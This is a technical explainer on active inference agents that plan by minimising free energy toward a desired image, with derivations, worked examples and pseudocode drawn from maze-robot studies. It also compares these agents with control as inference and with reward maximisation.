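# Goal-directed behaviour from active inference: choosing actions by minimising free energy with respect to a desired observation

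## Habits, goals and free energy

Active inference is a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, now also used in robotics and machine learning, in which perception and action both reduce a single quantity called variational free energy. The agent first learns to predict what its sensors will record. A person can then give it a goal by supplying a desired observation, such as a camera image of the place it should reach. The agent infers which values of its hidden variables would lead to that observation, and these values determine its actions. One part of the free energy grows as the predicted observation gets further from the desired one, and another grows as the agent departs from its habits.

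Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, trained such an agent, a simulated ball-shaped robot, in a T-shaped maze like those psychologists use with rats. The robot starts at the foot of the T. It earns 100 points for reaching an exit at the top left or top right, which ends the trial, and loses 10 for each collision with a wall. A reward loses a tenth of its value for every step of delay, so 100 points ten steps away count for about 35. The robot's only sensor is a 360-degree colour camera with 16 by 64 pixels. After 400,000 steps of practice, it left the maze quickly and cleanly, on some trials by the left exit and on others by the right.

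Suppose someone now gives the robot a picture taken at the left exit. Both exits give the same reward and are equally far from the start, so only the picture determines which one the robot should choose. A reward is a number that the agent receives from its environment, and a reinforcement learner is an agent that learns to maximise the expected sum of these numbers. A goal is a state to reach, such as a position or a view. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, keeps the same distinction. A goal can also be part of an image, with the rest masked out, or as much of some colour as possible.

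The robot's two ways of leaving the maze illustrate an older distinction in psychology between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. Habitual behaviour is fast and automatic, and the agent doesn't work out the consequences of its actions. Goal-directed behaviour uses knowledge of the world to find actions that lead to a chosen state, which is slower but lets the agent handle goals it has never pursued before. Researchers disagree about where habits come from. For the maze robot, a habit is what it does when it hasn't been given a goal, and reward shaped its habits. For Matsumoto and Tani (2020), in *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, a habit is a familiar pattern of movement that the agent has learned from example trajectories. *Active inference and learning* instead derives habits from goal-directed behaviour, treating them as whatever stays constant across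 it, which fits the familiar finding that repetition makes deliberate acts automatic.

### One hidden variable, two distributions

The maze robot's main component is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. At each step, the network takes in a hidden variable $z$, updates its memory, and predicts the current camera image and the next one. This learned network is called the world model, or generative model. A second network takes the same memory as input and outputs a movement. It is called the policy network because a policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. Han and colleagues call $z$ the intention because it feeds both the prediction and the movement. "Latent intention" is a safer name, because $z$ is a handful of numbers and does not imply that the robot is aware.

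In the maze robot, $z$ has only two dimensions, while a single camera image contains 3,072 numbers. This compression works because the maze's walls and colours are the same on every trial, so the network's weights can store them and $z$ has to carry only what varies with the robot's behaviour. Han and colleagues take this idea from predictive coding, a theory of the brain in which an internal model continually predicts incoming sensation and only the unpredicted remainder travels upward to correct the model. A small $z$ also makes it feasible to search for a way to reach a goal, because the search covers two numbers per step instead of thousands of pixel values.

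Habitual and goal-directed behaviour then differ in where $z$ comes from. The habitual prior, $p(z)$, is the probability distribution of $z$ when the agent has no goal. In the 2023 robot, this is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension, regardless of what the camera shows. In 2024, Han and colleagues replaced it with a distribution that a network computes from the sensory context. The agent behaves habitually when it draws $z$ from the prior and passes it to the policy network. In the maze, random noise in the first several draws determines whether the robot goes left or right.

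The posterior, $q(z)$, is the distribution of $z$ given further information. During training, that information is what the camera recorded next. When someone supplies a picture of the left exit, the picture is the information, and $q(z)$ is a goal-conditioned posterior. The same policy network takes samples from this posterior, so the robot does not have to learn to steer again.

To compare the two distributions one needs a measure of how far apart they are. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under $q$, of the logarithm of the ratio between them:

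$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p]=\int q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,dz$$

It is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise. When the prior is a standard bell curve and the posterior is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral reduces to

$$-\ln\sigma+\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{2}-\frac12$$

for each dimension. Moving the mean from 0 to 2 without changing the width costs 2 units. Leaving the mean at 0 but narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 costs about 1.8. So the divergence penalises precision as well as distance, and an agent that commits firmly to one perfectly ordinary value of $z$ still pays for the commitment. The order of the two distributions matters too. Because the average runs over $q$, the cost is steep when the posterior favours values that the prior makes very improbable, and comparatively mild when it ignores some of the values that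 the prior allows.

### The free-energy bound

How well does a world model account for an observation $x$? The natural score is $\ln p(x)$, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Its negative, $-\ln p(x)$, goes by the name of surprise, in a technical sense that has nothing to do with feeling surprised. Computing it directly means adding up the probability of $x$ over every value that $z$ could take, which is out of reach for any but the smallest models. The way round is to multiply and divide by $q(z)$ inside the sum:

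$$\ln p(x)=\ln\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz=\ln\int q(z)\,\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz$$

Now the integral is an average over $q$, and Jensen's inequality applies: the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. (The average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, whose base-10 logarithm is about 1.7, while their separate logarithms, 0 and 2, average 1.) Hence

$$\ln p(x)\;\ge\;\int q(z)\,\ln\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(x\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p]$$

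Variational free energy is the right-hand side with its sign reversed:

$$F=\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(x\mid z)\big]}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)]}_{\text{complexity}}\;\ge\;-\ln p(x)$$

Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprise that an agent can compute from its own $q$, its prior and its world model. The prediction-error part is called the accuracy term in the literature, although accuracy is high when the error is low. For camera images, the agent computes this error by comparing predicted and true pixel values. A pixel whose true value is 1 adds 0.223 to the error if the model predicted 0.8, and 1.609 if it predicted 0.2. The complexity term is the KL divergence of $q$ from the habitual prior.

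Matsumoto and Tani do the same derivation for whole sequences of observations, summing the terms over time. (Their final line mistakenly omits the logarithm from the accuracy term, and the training and planning losses that Han and colleagues gave in 2023 mistakenly lack the minus sign on the log-probabilities.) Working agents usually multiply the complexity term by a weight, $\beta$, to adjust the influence of habit. If $\beta$ is less than one, the total can drop below the surprise, so it is no longer a bound, though it is still a useful training objective.

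A simplified maze shows how the two terms trade off. Let $z$ have two values, left and right, each with prior probability 0.5. The camera records the left exit. The world model gives this view probability 0.8 if $z$ is left and 0.2 if $z$ is right. Averaged over the prior, the view has probability 0.5, so the surprise is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693.

| Probability that $q$ gives to "left" | Prediction error | Complexity | Free energy |
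|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as the prior) | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

Ignoring the evidence leaves a large prediction error. Jumping to certainty shrinks the error but adds so much complexity that, with these numbers, free energy is no lower than if the agent had ignored the evidence. Free energy is lowest at 0.8, the answer Bayes' rule gives, and there it equals the surprise.

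### Changing the belief or changing the view

That the minimum coincides with Bayes' rule is no accident. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, also write free energy as surprise plus a divergence:

$$F=-\ln p(x)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)]$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the exact posterior given by Bayes' rule. Once the camera has recorded $x$, the surprise is fixed, and the agent can lower $F$ only by moving $q$ towards the exact posterior. Changing the belief $q$ while the observation stays fixed is perception. ("Belief" in this literature means only a probability distribution.) Perception can lower free energy to the surprise but not below it.

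To lower the free energy further, the agent has to change what it observes. Suppose $q$ gives 0.8 to left, as in the best row of the table, but the camera now shows the right exit, so the free energy is 1.525. If the robot turns until the left exit comes into view, the free energy falls to 0.693 without any change in belief. The complexity term does not contain $x$, so with $q$ held fixed, action can lower the free energy only through the accuracy term, by bringing about the observations that the agent already predicts.

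In the scheme of Friston and colleagues, whether an agent acts or revises its belief depends on precision, the inverse of the variance that the model assigns to each source of noise. They simulated an agent whose model predicted that it would travel endlessly around a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never quite repeats. The environment contained no such motion, and without action the agent would have drifted to a standstill. But the model assigned its predicted motion a standard deviation of only 0.00034, so sensory evidence could barely change the prediction. Action instead reduced the mismatch by driving the agent around the loop. When an outside force pushed the agent, action cancelled the push.

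Friston and colleagues report that nearly everyone who meets the theory objects that an agent that avoids surprise should find a dark room and stay there. They agree that this is a fair description of going to bed, but reply that staying in the room eventually becomes surprising, because dehydration or low blood sugar sets in. This reply works only if the agent's model already assigns low probability to thirst and hunger. What an agent should pursue therefore depends on its prior expectations, which have to be supplied by evolution, a training set, a programmer or some other source. Later work in this tradition also uses a separate planning objective, expected free energy, which favours gaining information as well as reaching preferred outcomes. The maze robot uses only variational free energy, and treats the desired image as something it will observe at some point within the next 16 steps.

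### Origins, 1996 to 2010

Specifying a goal as a sensation is older than the free-energy vocabulary. Tani (1996), in *Model-Based Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation from the Dynamical Systems Perspective*, used a wheeled robot with a laser range finder that steered itself towards open space, so its only decision was whether to keep to the current branch or take the new one at each fork. The robot wandered at random, and from 193 recorded steps a recurrent network learned to predict the sensor readings that a series of decisions would produce. Tani then specified a destination by the reading the robot would get there, and the robot searched for decisions that reduced the error between the predicted and desired readings, with an added penalty for distance. He distinguished this from skill-based learning, in which a robot masters one fixed task such as returning home. In one test the search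 produced four plans. Two were close to the best route, one included a pointless loop, and the fourth led to the wrong place because the sensor reading there resembled the one at the goal. Better hardware would make such mistakes rarer but would not rule them out, since an observation identifies a place only if other places look different. Tani's cost function also had no prior, so it did not penalise unfamiliar behaviour. Matsumoto and Tani later identified this as a defect of such planners, because a robot with many joints cannot try every combination of movements in training, and an unrestrained search tends to settle on combinations whose outcomes the model never learned.

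Friston and colleagues, working from brain theory, proposed replacing reward by describing good behaviour as a set of prior expectations about sensations. They tested this on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They designed an environment whose forces carried the car to the hilltop, and for 16 trials the agent observed this motion without acting. Then they removed those forces and let the agent act. Its model now predicted arrival at the top, and its actions fulfilled the prediction, even against a simulated wind. As they lowered the precision of those expectations, the car first rocked back and forth more than necessary, then moved hesitantly at the bottom, and finally no longer climbed against gravity. Sixteen trials is very few, but the agent started with the correct form of the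 equations of motion, and the designed environment supplied the guidance that normally comes from a reward function. The result therefore shows that expectations can replace reward, but is poor evidence that they speed up learning. By 2010 Friston's group had extended the approach to eye and arm movements, including a simulated arm that reached for a target because its model predicted that the finger would be drawn there, as if by an elastic band. However, giving the car a different destination would have required instilling new expectations in a newly designed environment, whereas Tani's robot needed only a different sensor reading.

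## How a plan is inferred from a desired observation

Tani's later robots still take a goal as a sensor reading, and they add the prior that his 1996 cost function lacked. After training has fitted the network's weights to past observations, the programmer freezes them all, so the world model, the habitual prior and the policy network don't change during planning. The desired future image then replaces the recorded one in the free energy, and an optimiser adjusts the means and standard deviations of $z$ until the free energy stops falling.

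Han, Tani and Doya (2021), in *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference*, tried this with a simulated ball-shaped robot that starts near the middle of an arena with obstacles. In each trial, either the southeast or the northwest corner gives a reward of 100, but the robot cannot see which. After training, it habitually tried one corner and then the other. The robot's four cameras always face east, south, west and north, so their images depend only on its position, and a picture taken in the southeast corner identifies that corner.

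### The planning objective

At time step $t$, the search minimises

$$F_{\text{plan}}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z_{t-1})\,\|\,p(z_{t-1})]-\ln p(x_t=\bar{x}_t)}_{\text{fit to the present}}+\sum_{\tau=0}^{7}\Big(\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z_{t+\tau})\,\|\,p(z_{t+\tau})]}_{\text{complexity}}\;\underbrace{-\,c_\tau\ln p(x_{t+\tau+1}=x_{\text{goal}})}_{\text{goal error}}\Big)$$

Here $\bar{x}_t$ is what the cameras show now and $x_{\text{goal}}$ is the desired observation. The weights $c_\tau$ sum to one and spread the goal error over the eight steps at which the robot might arrive.

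The search adjusts the future values of $z$. It also adjusts $z_{t-1}$, from the step just completed, so that the model's prediction of the present image matches the real one. Without this matching term, the optimiser could reduce the goal error by starting the plan from a false position, closer to the goal than the robot really is.

The goal error compares the desired image with each of the next eight predicted images, pixel by pixel, as in training. It seldom reaches zero, because a pixel whose desired brightness is 0.5 adds 0.693 even when the prediction is exactly right. The optimiser can therefore only minimise the total, and in practice it stops after a fixed number of updates.

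The free energy also penalises each $z$ in the plan for diverging from the habitual prior. Later versions weight this penalty by $\beta$. In this robot, a network computes the prior from memory, and the memory at each planned step depends on the steps before it. The prior for the fourth step is therefore the habit the robot would have after taking the first three. In the formula Han and colleagues printed in 2023, the complexity sum starts at $z_{t+1}$, so the $z$ behind the next movement has no penalty, though this may be an indexing error.

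Other planners from the same group differ in how much of the past they fit. GLean, Matsumoto and Tani's planner, compares predictions with observations only at the first and last steps of a plan. *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference* (Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, T-GLean, which uses a window of 70 steps in simulation. Up to half of the window covers the recent past, where $z$ has to account for the recorded sensor data, and the rest covers the future, where $z$ has to lead to the goal. The paper calls the term for the future part "expected free energy", but it consists of goal error and complexity and doesn't include information gain.

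Matsumoto, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference with Dynamic Planning and Information Gain in Continuous Space*, added the missing information gain term. Their agent samples several possible futures, infers what $z$ would be after observing each one, and computes the divergence of that posterior from the prior. It subtracts this divergence from the goal error and chooses the future with the lowest score. The 2021 objective penalises a large divergence, but this one favours it, because it means the agent would learn something. The less the sampled futures differ, the more weight the goal error gets, because there is less left to learn.

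### When the agent expects to arrive

Nobody tells the maze robot how many steps away the goal is. The optimiser works this out by adjusting eight scores $a_0,\dots,a_7$, which a softmax function turns into weights:

$$c_\tau=\frac{e^{a_\tau}}{\sum_i e^{a_i}}$$

All the scores start at zero, so each step begins with a weight of one eighth. Write $e_\tau$ for the goal error at step $\tau$ before weighting. The slope of the total goal error with respect to one score is

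$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_k}\sum_\tau c_\tau e_\tau=c_k\Big(e_k-\sum_\tau c_\tau e_\tau\Big)$$

The weight therefore tends to move towards steps whose error is below the current average. For example, if a plan has three steps with errors of 6, 2 and 4, equal weights give an average error of 4. One update with a step size of 1 changes the weights to about 0.15, 0.56 and 0.29, and the average falls to 3.2. Changing the weights also affects how $z$ is optimised, because a predicted image with a larger weight has more influence on the plan.

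Han and colleagues describe $c_\tau$ as the probability of reaching the goal at that step, but this is a loose description because no term penalises certainty about the arrival time. A search that ran long enough would put all the weight on the single best step, even if it was only slightly better than the others. A penalty for departing from equal weights, like the one on $z$, would instead make the weights proportional to $e^{-e_\tau}$. Concentrated weights also mean that a plan needs to produce the desired view only once, so the robot may drive past the goal. This does no harm in the maze because the trial ends when the robot reaches the goal.

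GLean fixes the arrival time in advance. Its plans last 30 steps in a simple two-dimensional task and 80 for a simulated robot arm, and an agent that arrives early should stand still until the end. T-GLean's network instead learns to output, at every step, the probability that the goal has been reached. The agent stops at the step where this probability peaks, if the peak is above a threshold.

In 2024 Han and colleagues dropped the arrival weights altogether. During training they paired each current image with one drawn at random from later in the same trial. A single $z$ then predicts the present view and a view at some unspecified later time $t'$, and the objective shrinks to

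$$-\ln p(x_t=\bar{x}_t\mid z_t)-\ln p(x_{t'}=x_{\text{goal}}\mid z_t)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)]$$

This is far easier to search, but it gives no estimate of when the robot will arrive.

None of these objectives directly favours a short route over a long one. The 2021 robot makes up for this when it chooses among finished plans, as the pseudocode below shows. Matsumoto and colleagues added an explicit penalty for travel time to T-GLean, which raised the share of short routes from about half to over 90% in a task where the training examples contained equal numbers of short and long routes.

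### Two ways of searching

Most of these planners use backpropagation through time. The network runs forward with trial $z$ values to predict a sequence of images. The computer then works backwards from the errors to find how a small change in each $z$ would affect the total, and moves every $z$ a little in the direction that lowers it. This search can get stuck in a poor plan whose immediate neighbours are all worse. Han and colleagues therefore start 16 searches from random values and run them in parallel, hoping that at least one finds a good plan. They draw new random values at every real step, so the robot doesn't build on its previous plan and could in principle switch between two equally good routes on the way.

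The 2021 and 2023 robots feed the network the mean of each $z$ instead of samples from its distribution, to keep random noise out of the predictions. As a side effect, which the papers don't discuss, the standard deviation no longer influences any predicted image. Only the complexity term depends on it, and that term is lowest when the standard deviation equals the prior's. The goal-conditioned posterior is then in effect a single best value of $z$ with the prior's standard deviation around it. For the 2023 robot, whose prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the complexity of each dimension reduces to $\mu^2/2$, half the squared distance from the prior's mean.

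The 2024 robot uses the cross-entropy method, an evolutionary search that doesn't require gradients and is unrelated to the cross-entropy that measures pixel errors. The computer draws 256 candidate settings, scores each by its free energy, keeps the best 32, and draws the next 256 from a distribution fitted to those 32. It repeats this for at most 16 rounds. The method suits this robot because the search only has to set eight numbers, the four means and four deviations of one four-dimensional $z$. The 2023 robot plans 16 steps ahead with a two-dimensional $z$, and its search has to set about 84 numbers, including the arrival weights.

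| Planner | What the search adjusts | Method | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLean | $z$ at every step of the plan | backpropagation | 500 or 1,000 updates, once, before the agent moves |
| 2021 maze robot | $z$ at 9 steps, 8 arrival weights | backpropagation | 16 plans, 1,000 updates, at every step |
| T-GLean | $z$ in a window of past and future steps | backpropagation | 500 updates at every step in simulation, 100 on a real robot |
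| 2023 maze robot | $z$ at 17 steps, 16 arrival weights | backpropagation | 32 plans, 100 updates, at every step |
| 2024 maze robot | one $z$ | cross-entropy method | up to 16 rounds of 256 candidates, at every step |

### From z to movement

A plan in terms of $z$ must be converted into motor commands before the robot can move. GLean and T-GLean predict the robot's joint angles along with what it will see. An inverse model takes the predicted angles for the next step as targets and computes the commands needed to reach them. The inverse model can be a PID controller, a standard feedback device that sets the force on each joint according to the gap between its target and actual angle. The approach requires recordings of good movements from which the network can learn the angles.

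Han and colleagues object to that requirement for recordings, and to the assumption that somebody knows which joint torques will bring the hand to a given position. The first objection is fair. The second applies more to how Matsumoto and Tani made their training movements, using a custom routine that converted workspace positions into arm movements, than to the planner itself, which already outputs joint angles.

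The maze robots have no inverse model, because their shared policy network outputs movements directly. Reinforcement learning has trained this network to reach exits quickly and avoid walls, so a goal-directed robot also has those skills. But the world model predicts the next images from $z$ and the memory, without receiving the movement as an input. The policy network produces the movement separately, so a plan works only to the extent that training has made the predicted images and the movement agree.

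Matsumoto and colleagues argue that searching $z$ takes less computation than searching movements because $z$ has fewer dimensions, especially in robots with many joints. These experiments support this only weakly. T-GLean's humanoid robot has 14 controlled joint angles and 12 latent dimensions per step. The maze robot's movement and its $z$ each have two dimensions in the 2023 version, and the 2024 version uses four latent dimensions for the same two-number movement. Since $z$ has no fewer dimensions than the movement in the maze robots, the benefit there must come from the fact that a typical $z$ produces a movement the policy network has learned to make, whereas a random pair of movement numbers may send the robot into a wall.

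### Goals as loss functions

The goal enters the objective only through the error term, so changing that term changes the kind of goal. A masked image, for example, restricts the sum to some of the pixels, which is useful when only part of the view matters.

For a colour goal, Han and colleagues in 2023 replaced the goal error with a smooth measure of how close each predicted pixel value is to the chosen colour. Such a goal concerns the whole route and not a moment of arrival, so they gave every future step a weight of 1. In 2024 they used a plain count instead. Let $n$ be the number of predicted colour values, three per pixel, that lie within 0.25 of the target colour. The loss is then

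$$L_{\text{see more}}=-5\,n\qquad\text{or}\qquad L_{\text{avoid}}=100\,n$$

The signs in the paper are reversed, so a robot that minimised the loss as printed would avoid the colour it should seek. A count is constant almost everywhere and changes only in jumps, so it gives backpropagation no useful gradient. The cross-entropy method still works because it requires only a score for each candidate plan.

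The count also shows how a loss can differ from what its designer meant. If the target is pure red, with values 1, 0 and 0 for red, green and blue, a red pixel adds 3 to $n$. A black pixel adds 2, because its green and blue values match, and a white or blue pixel adds 1. A loss meant to favour red therefore also favours black over white or blue. In the T-maze, the robots still nearly always went to the correct place. The factors 5 and 100 are another weak point, since Han and colleagues tuned them by hand. A log-probability and a complexity have the same units, which gives them a natural relative weighting. A count of pixel values has no such weighting against complexity, so somebody has to choose how much departure from habit to accept for slightly more red.

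A goal can also be given as a sentence or a code. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024) describes a robot that receives its goal as a sentence. With all the weights fixed, the search adjusts latent variables until the network's predicted sentence matches the given one. The same variables generate the movements and the expected images. T-GLean accepts a short code for the type of goal, which can be a process with no end point, such as circling an obstacle clockwise. T-GLean is trained to predict this code at every step.

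### Goals as inputs

The usual way to build an agent that can pursue many goals is goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. In each training trial, the agent receives a goal as an extra input and earns a reward for reaching it. After enough trials, the policy network takes in the current view and the goal and outputs a movement without a search.

Han and colleagues see two drawbacks in goal-conditioned agents. First, goals have to be part of training, whereas their own robot learns only to predict images and earn rewards, and is given its test goals afterwards. Second, the agent needs a complete description of the goal, and it is unclear what that would be for "see more red", since an all-red image may correspond to no place in the maze. The second objection is too broad, because their own 2023 survey of the field mentions goal-conditioned agents that take a feature or a sentence as the goal.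 Still, the designer of such an agent must decide on the form of the goals before training, whereas the designer of a planner can write a new loss afterwards. Even with a new loss, the planner may be unable to reach places that its habits never take it to.

Goal-directed action requires a new search at every step, so it takes much more computation than habit. A habitual movement takes one forward pass through the network, while a goal-directed one takes the 2021 robot 16,000 passes forward and back, each covering nine time steps. For their humanoid robot, Matsumoto and colleagues had to cut the updates per step from 500 to 100 and replace the camera image with two numbers, the angles of the head as it tracked the object. The 2024 maze robot can stop its search early. It normally acts on a blend of the habitual and goal-directed $z$, weighted towards whichever has the smaller variance, and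 it ends the search once the blend's average standard deviation is 0.05 or less. If the habit is precise enough, one round is enough. If the same goal comes up often, a programmer can also train a small network to output the inferred $z$ directly, as Han and colleagues did in 2023, which creates a fast new habit that works only for that goal.

### One step in the maze

The complete procedure for the 2021 robot follows. "Error" means a negative log-probability, and "KL" means the divergence from the habitual prior.

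```
freeze all network weights
G = goal image

at every real step t:
    X = current camera images
    for each of 16 plans:
        set the means and deviations of z[t-1] ... z[t+7] at random
        set the arrival scores a[0] ... a[7] to 0

    repeat 1,000 times, for all plans in parallel:
        c = softmax(a)
        run the network forward, using the means as z
        F = KL(z[t-1]) + error(predicted x[t], X)
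        for k = 0 ... 7:
            F = F + KL(z[t+k]) + c[k] * error(predicted x[t+k+1], G)
        backpropagate; adjust means, deviations and a to lower F

    discard the 8 plans with the highest F
    keep the plan with the smallest sum of c[k] * (k+1)
    give its z[t] to the network
    make the movement that the policy network outputs
```

Suppose the robot is in the middle of the arena and its goal is the picture from the southeast corner. (The numbers in this example are invented.) By habit, it would try the northwest corner first on this trial. The 16 plans start as random sequences of $z$, so their predicted images don't head toward any particular place. In one plan, the image predicted for the sixth step happens to show a little of the southeast corner. That image's error is below the plan's average, so its weight grows, and the updates concentrate on bringing it closer to the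 goal. Meanwhile, the present-fit term keeps the start of the plan in the middle of the arena, and the complexity term keeps each $z$ near what the robot might do by habit.

After 1,000 updates, this plan has a weight of 0.8 on the sixth step and 0.2 on the seventh, so its expected arrival time is 6.2 steps. Another plan goes round the far side of an obstacle and arrives at step 8. Both are among the eight plans with the lowest free energy, and the robot picks the shorter one. The policy network turns the first $z$ of that plan into a movement of up to 2 units along each axis. The robot makes only this movement and does not carry out the plan's remaining seven steps. The cameras then take new pictures, and the next search begins from the robot's new position.

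## Derivations that compare it with maximising reward

The robot in the arena drives to the southeast corner because someone gave it a picture of that corner as its goal. A reinforcement learner rewarded for reaching the corner would often make the same movements. To find the cases in which the two would move differently, theorists turn rewards into probabilities so that they can write rewards and goals in the same mathematical form.

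### Rewards as log-probabilities

Control as inference is a family of methods that treat the choice of actions as a problem of probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable $O_t$ to every time step, which is 1 if the agent behaved optimally at that step. Its probability depends on the reward $r$ for taking action $u_t$ in state $s_t$:

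$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,u_t)=e^{\,r(s_t,u_t)}$$

The agent then treats every $O_t$ as if it had observed a 1, and infers which actions would explain this. The maze robot does the same with a picture of the exit in place of "I did well". By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, given success at every step, is

$$p(\tau\mid O_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;\Big[p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,u_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,u_t)\Big)$$

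In a deterministic world, the bracket is the same for every trajectory that can happen, so their relative probabilities depend only on total reward. If only two routes are possible, with total rewards of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the rewards were ten times larger, the better route's probability would be above 0.9999. An agent that acts on these probabilities maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its policy, a bonus for varied behaviour. This bonus matters less as the rewards grow, and in the limit Levine recovers ordinary reinforcement learning.

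Because a probability can't exceed 1, the rewards in this formula must not be positive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to shift a bounded reward downwards without changing the optimal policy. This works if all trials have the same number of steps, but if a trial ends at the exit, the shift penalises every step spent in the maze.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes the deeper objection that $e^r$ is not the probability that an action is optimal. An agent that has not yet learned which exit leads to reward should be unsure which action is best, and $e^r$ doesn't represent that uncertainty. Agents that use $e^r$ as this probability can therefore do badly even in simple tasks that require long, deliberate exploration.

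The same exponential turns a reward into a preferred observation. Given a reward $r(x)$ for each observation $x$, the preferred distribution is

$$\tilde p(x)=\frac{e^{\kappa r(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{\kappa r(x')}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharp the preference is. Observations with rewards of 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 when $\kappa$ is 1, and 0.993 and 0.007 when $\kappa$ is 5. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect on $\tilde p$. Doubling every reward does, although a reward maximiser would rank its options exactly as before.

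The reverse conversion takes a logarithm. Changing the sign of the maze robot's goal error gives a reward, $r=\ln p(x_{\text{goal}}\mid z)$. Unlike the reward in the maze, the agent computes this one from its own predictions, so a plan that fails can score highly if the world model is poor. A picture also ranks outcomes more crudely than a reward function does. A picture of the left exit contains no information about collisions, so the robot avoids walls only because of habits it learned from reward.

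### When matching preferences maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, proved when an active inference agent collects as much reward as possible. Their agent chooses between action sequences by predicting the states that each would lead to and comparing those predictions with its preferences. If it can see the state directly, it minimises

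$$G(u)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(s\mid u)\,\|\,\tilde p(s)]$$

which is expected free energy in its simplest form. The agent tries to match a distribution, and matching is not the same as maximising. Suppose one action leads to a state with reward 1 for certain, and another leads there with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a state with reward 0. When $\kappa$ is 1, the preferred probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The certain action is 0.313 away from them and the uncertain one only 0.002, so the agent picks the uncertain action and gives up 0.3 of expected reward. When $\kappa$ is 5, the divergences are 0.007 and 0.896, and it picks the certain one. The switch comes at a $\kappa$ of about 2.04.

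Da Costa and colleagues therefore let this sharpness, which they write as $\beta$, go to infinity, so that only the states with the highest reward keep any probability. They also assume a finite set of states, a fixed number of steps, and an agent that knows the rewards and the probability of every transition. An agent that can't see the state directly must infer it exactly. Under these conditions, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. When several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, a reward maximiser would be indifferent between them, but this agent takes the one that leaves the future state most uncertain, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options open.

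However, the best fixed sequence of actions can be worse than a policy that reacts to events. Suppose action A leads at random to one of two rooms, and each room needs a different second action to reach the goal. Any sequence that starts with A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds 60% of the time whatever follows. An agent that compares fixed sequences therefore chooses B, while an agent that expects to see which room it is in before its second action chooses A and always succeeds.

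For this reason, the standard active inference scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans a single step ahead. A recursive version, sophisticated inference, has this guarantee for any finite number of steps. Like classical backward induction, it finds the best last action for every possible state, then the best second-to-last action given those choices, and so on back to the present. As published, sophisticated inference only approximates the state, so the proof describes an ideal version of it. The maze robots also compare fixed sequences, in their case of $z$. They search again after every step, which lets them react once they are in the room but does not raise the score of A beforehand.

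### Counting on luck

Randomness causes a different problem for control as inference. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 2 for certain, while another gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Expected reward favours the certain action, by 2 to 0.5. Plain conditioning on success scores an action by $\ln\mathbb{E}[e^r]$ instead. The certain action still scores 2, but the gamble scores

$$\ln\big(0.1\,e^{5}+0.9\,e^{0}\big)=\ln 15.74\approx 2.76$$

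and wins. (Subtracting 5 from all the rewards, to make $e^r$ a proper probability, lowers both scores by 5.)

The gamble scores higher because conditioning on success changes the agent's beliefs about chance as well as about its own action. If the agent gambled and did well, it probably won, so the probability of a win rises from 0.1 to 0.943. The agent in effect counts on an expected reward of 4.714, and subtracting a KL divergence of 1.958 for departing from the true odds leaves a score of 2.756. Levine describes this as an agent that believes it has some control over the dynamics of the world. Sharper preferences make the problem worse, and if $\kappa$ is 10, the gamble's score divided by $\kappa$ is 4.77, close to the reward for winning.

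Levine avoids this by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and letting inference change only the policy. The gamble's score then falls back to 0.5, and the agent gambles 18% of the time instead of 68%. The remaining gambling is due to the entropy bonus, and it shrinks towards zero as the rewards grow. Da Costa and colleagues avoid the problem in the same way, since their agent predicts future states from the true transition probabilities.

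The maze robots have no such safeguard. Their $z$ encodes whatever varies from trial to trial, which can include chance events as well as the robot's own choices. For example, the short route to the left exit might have a door that is open on one trial in ten, while a detour is always open. If the robot habitually heads for the door on 19 trials out of 20, getting through it has a prior probability of 0.095, and taking the detour has a prior probability of 0.05. Both routes end with the view in the goal picture, so they differ only in the complexity term, which is 2.35 for the door and 3.00 for the detour. The robot therefore heads for a door that is probably shut, whereas a reward maximiser would take the detour.

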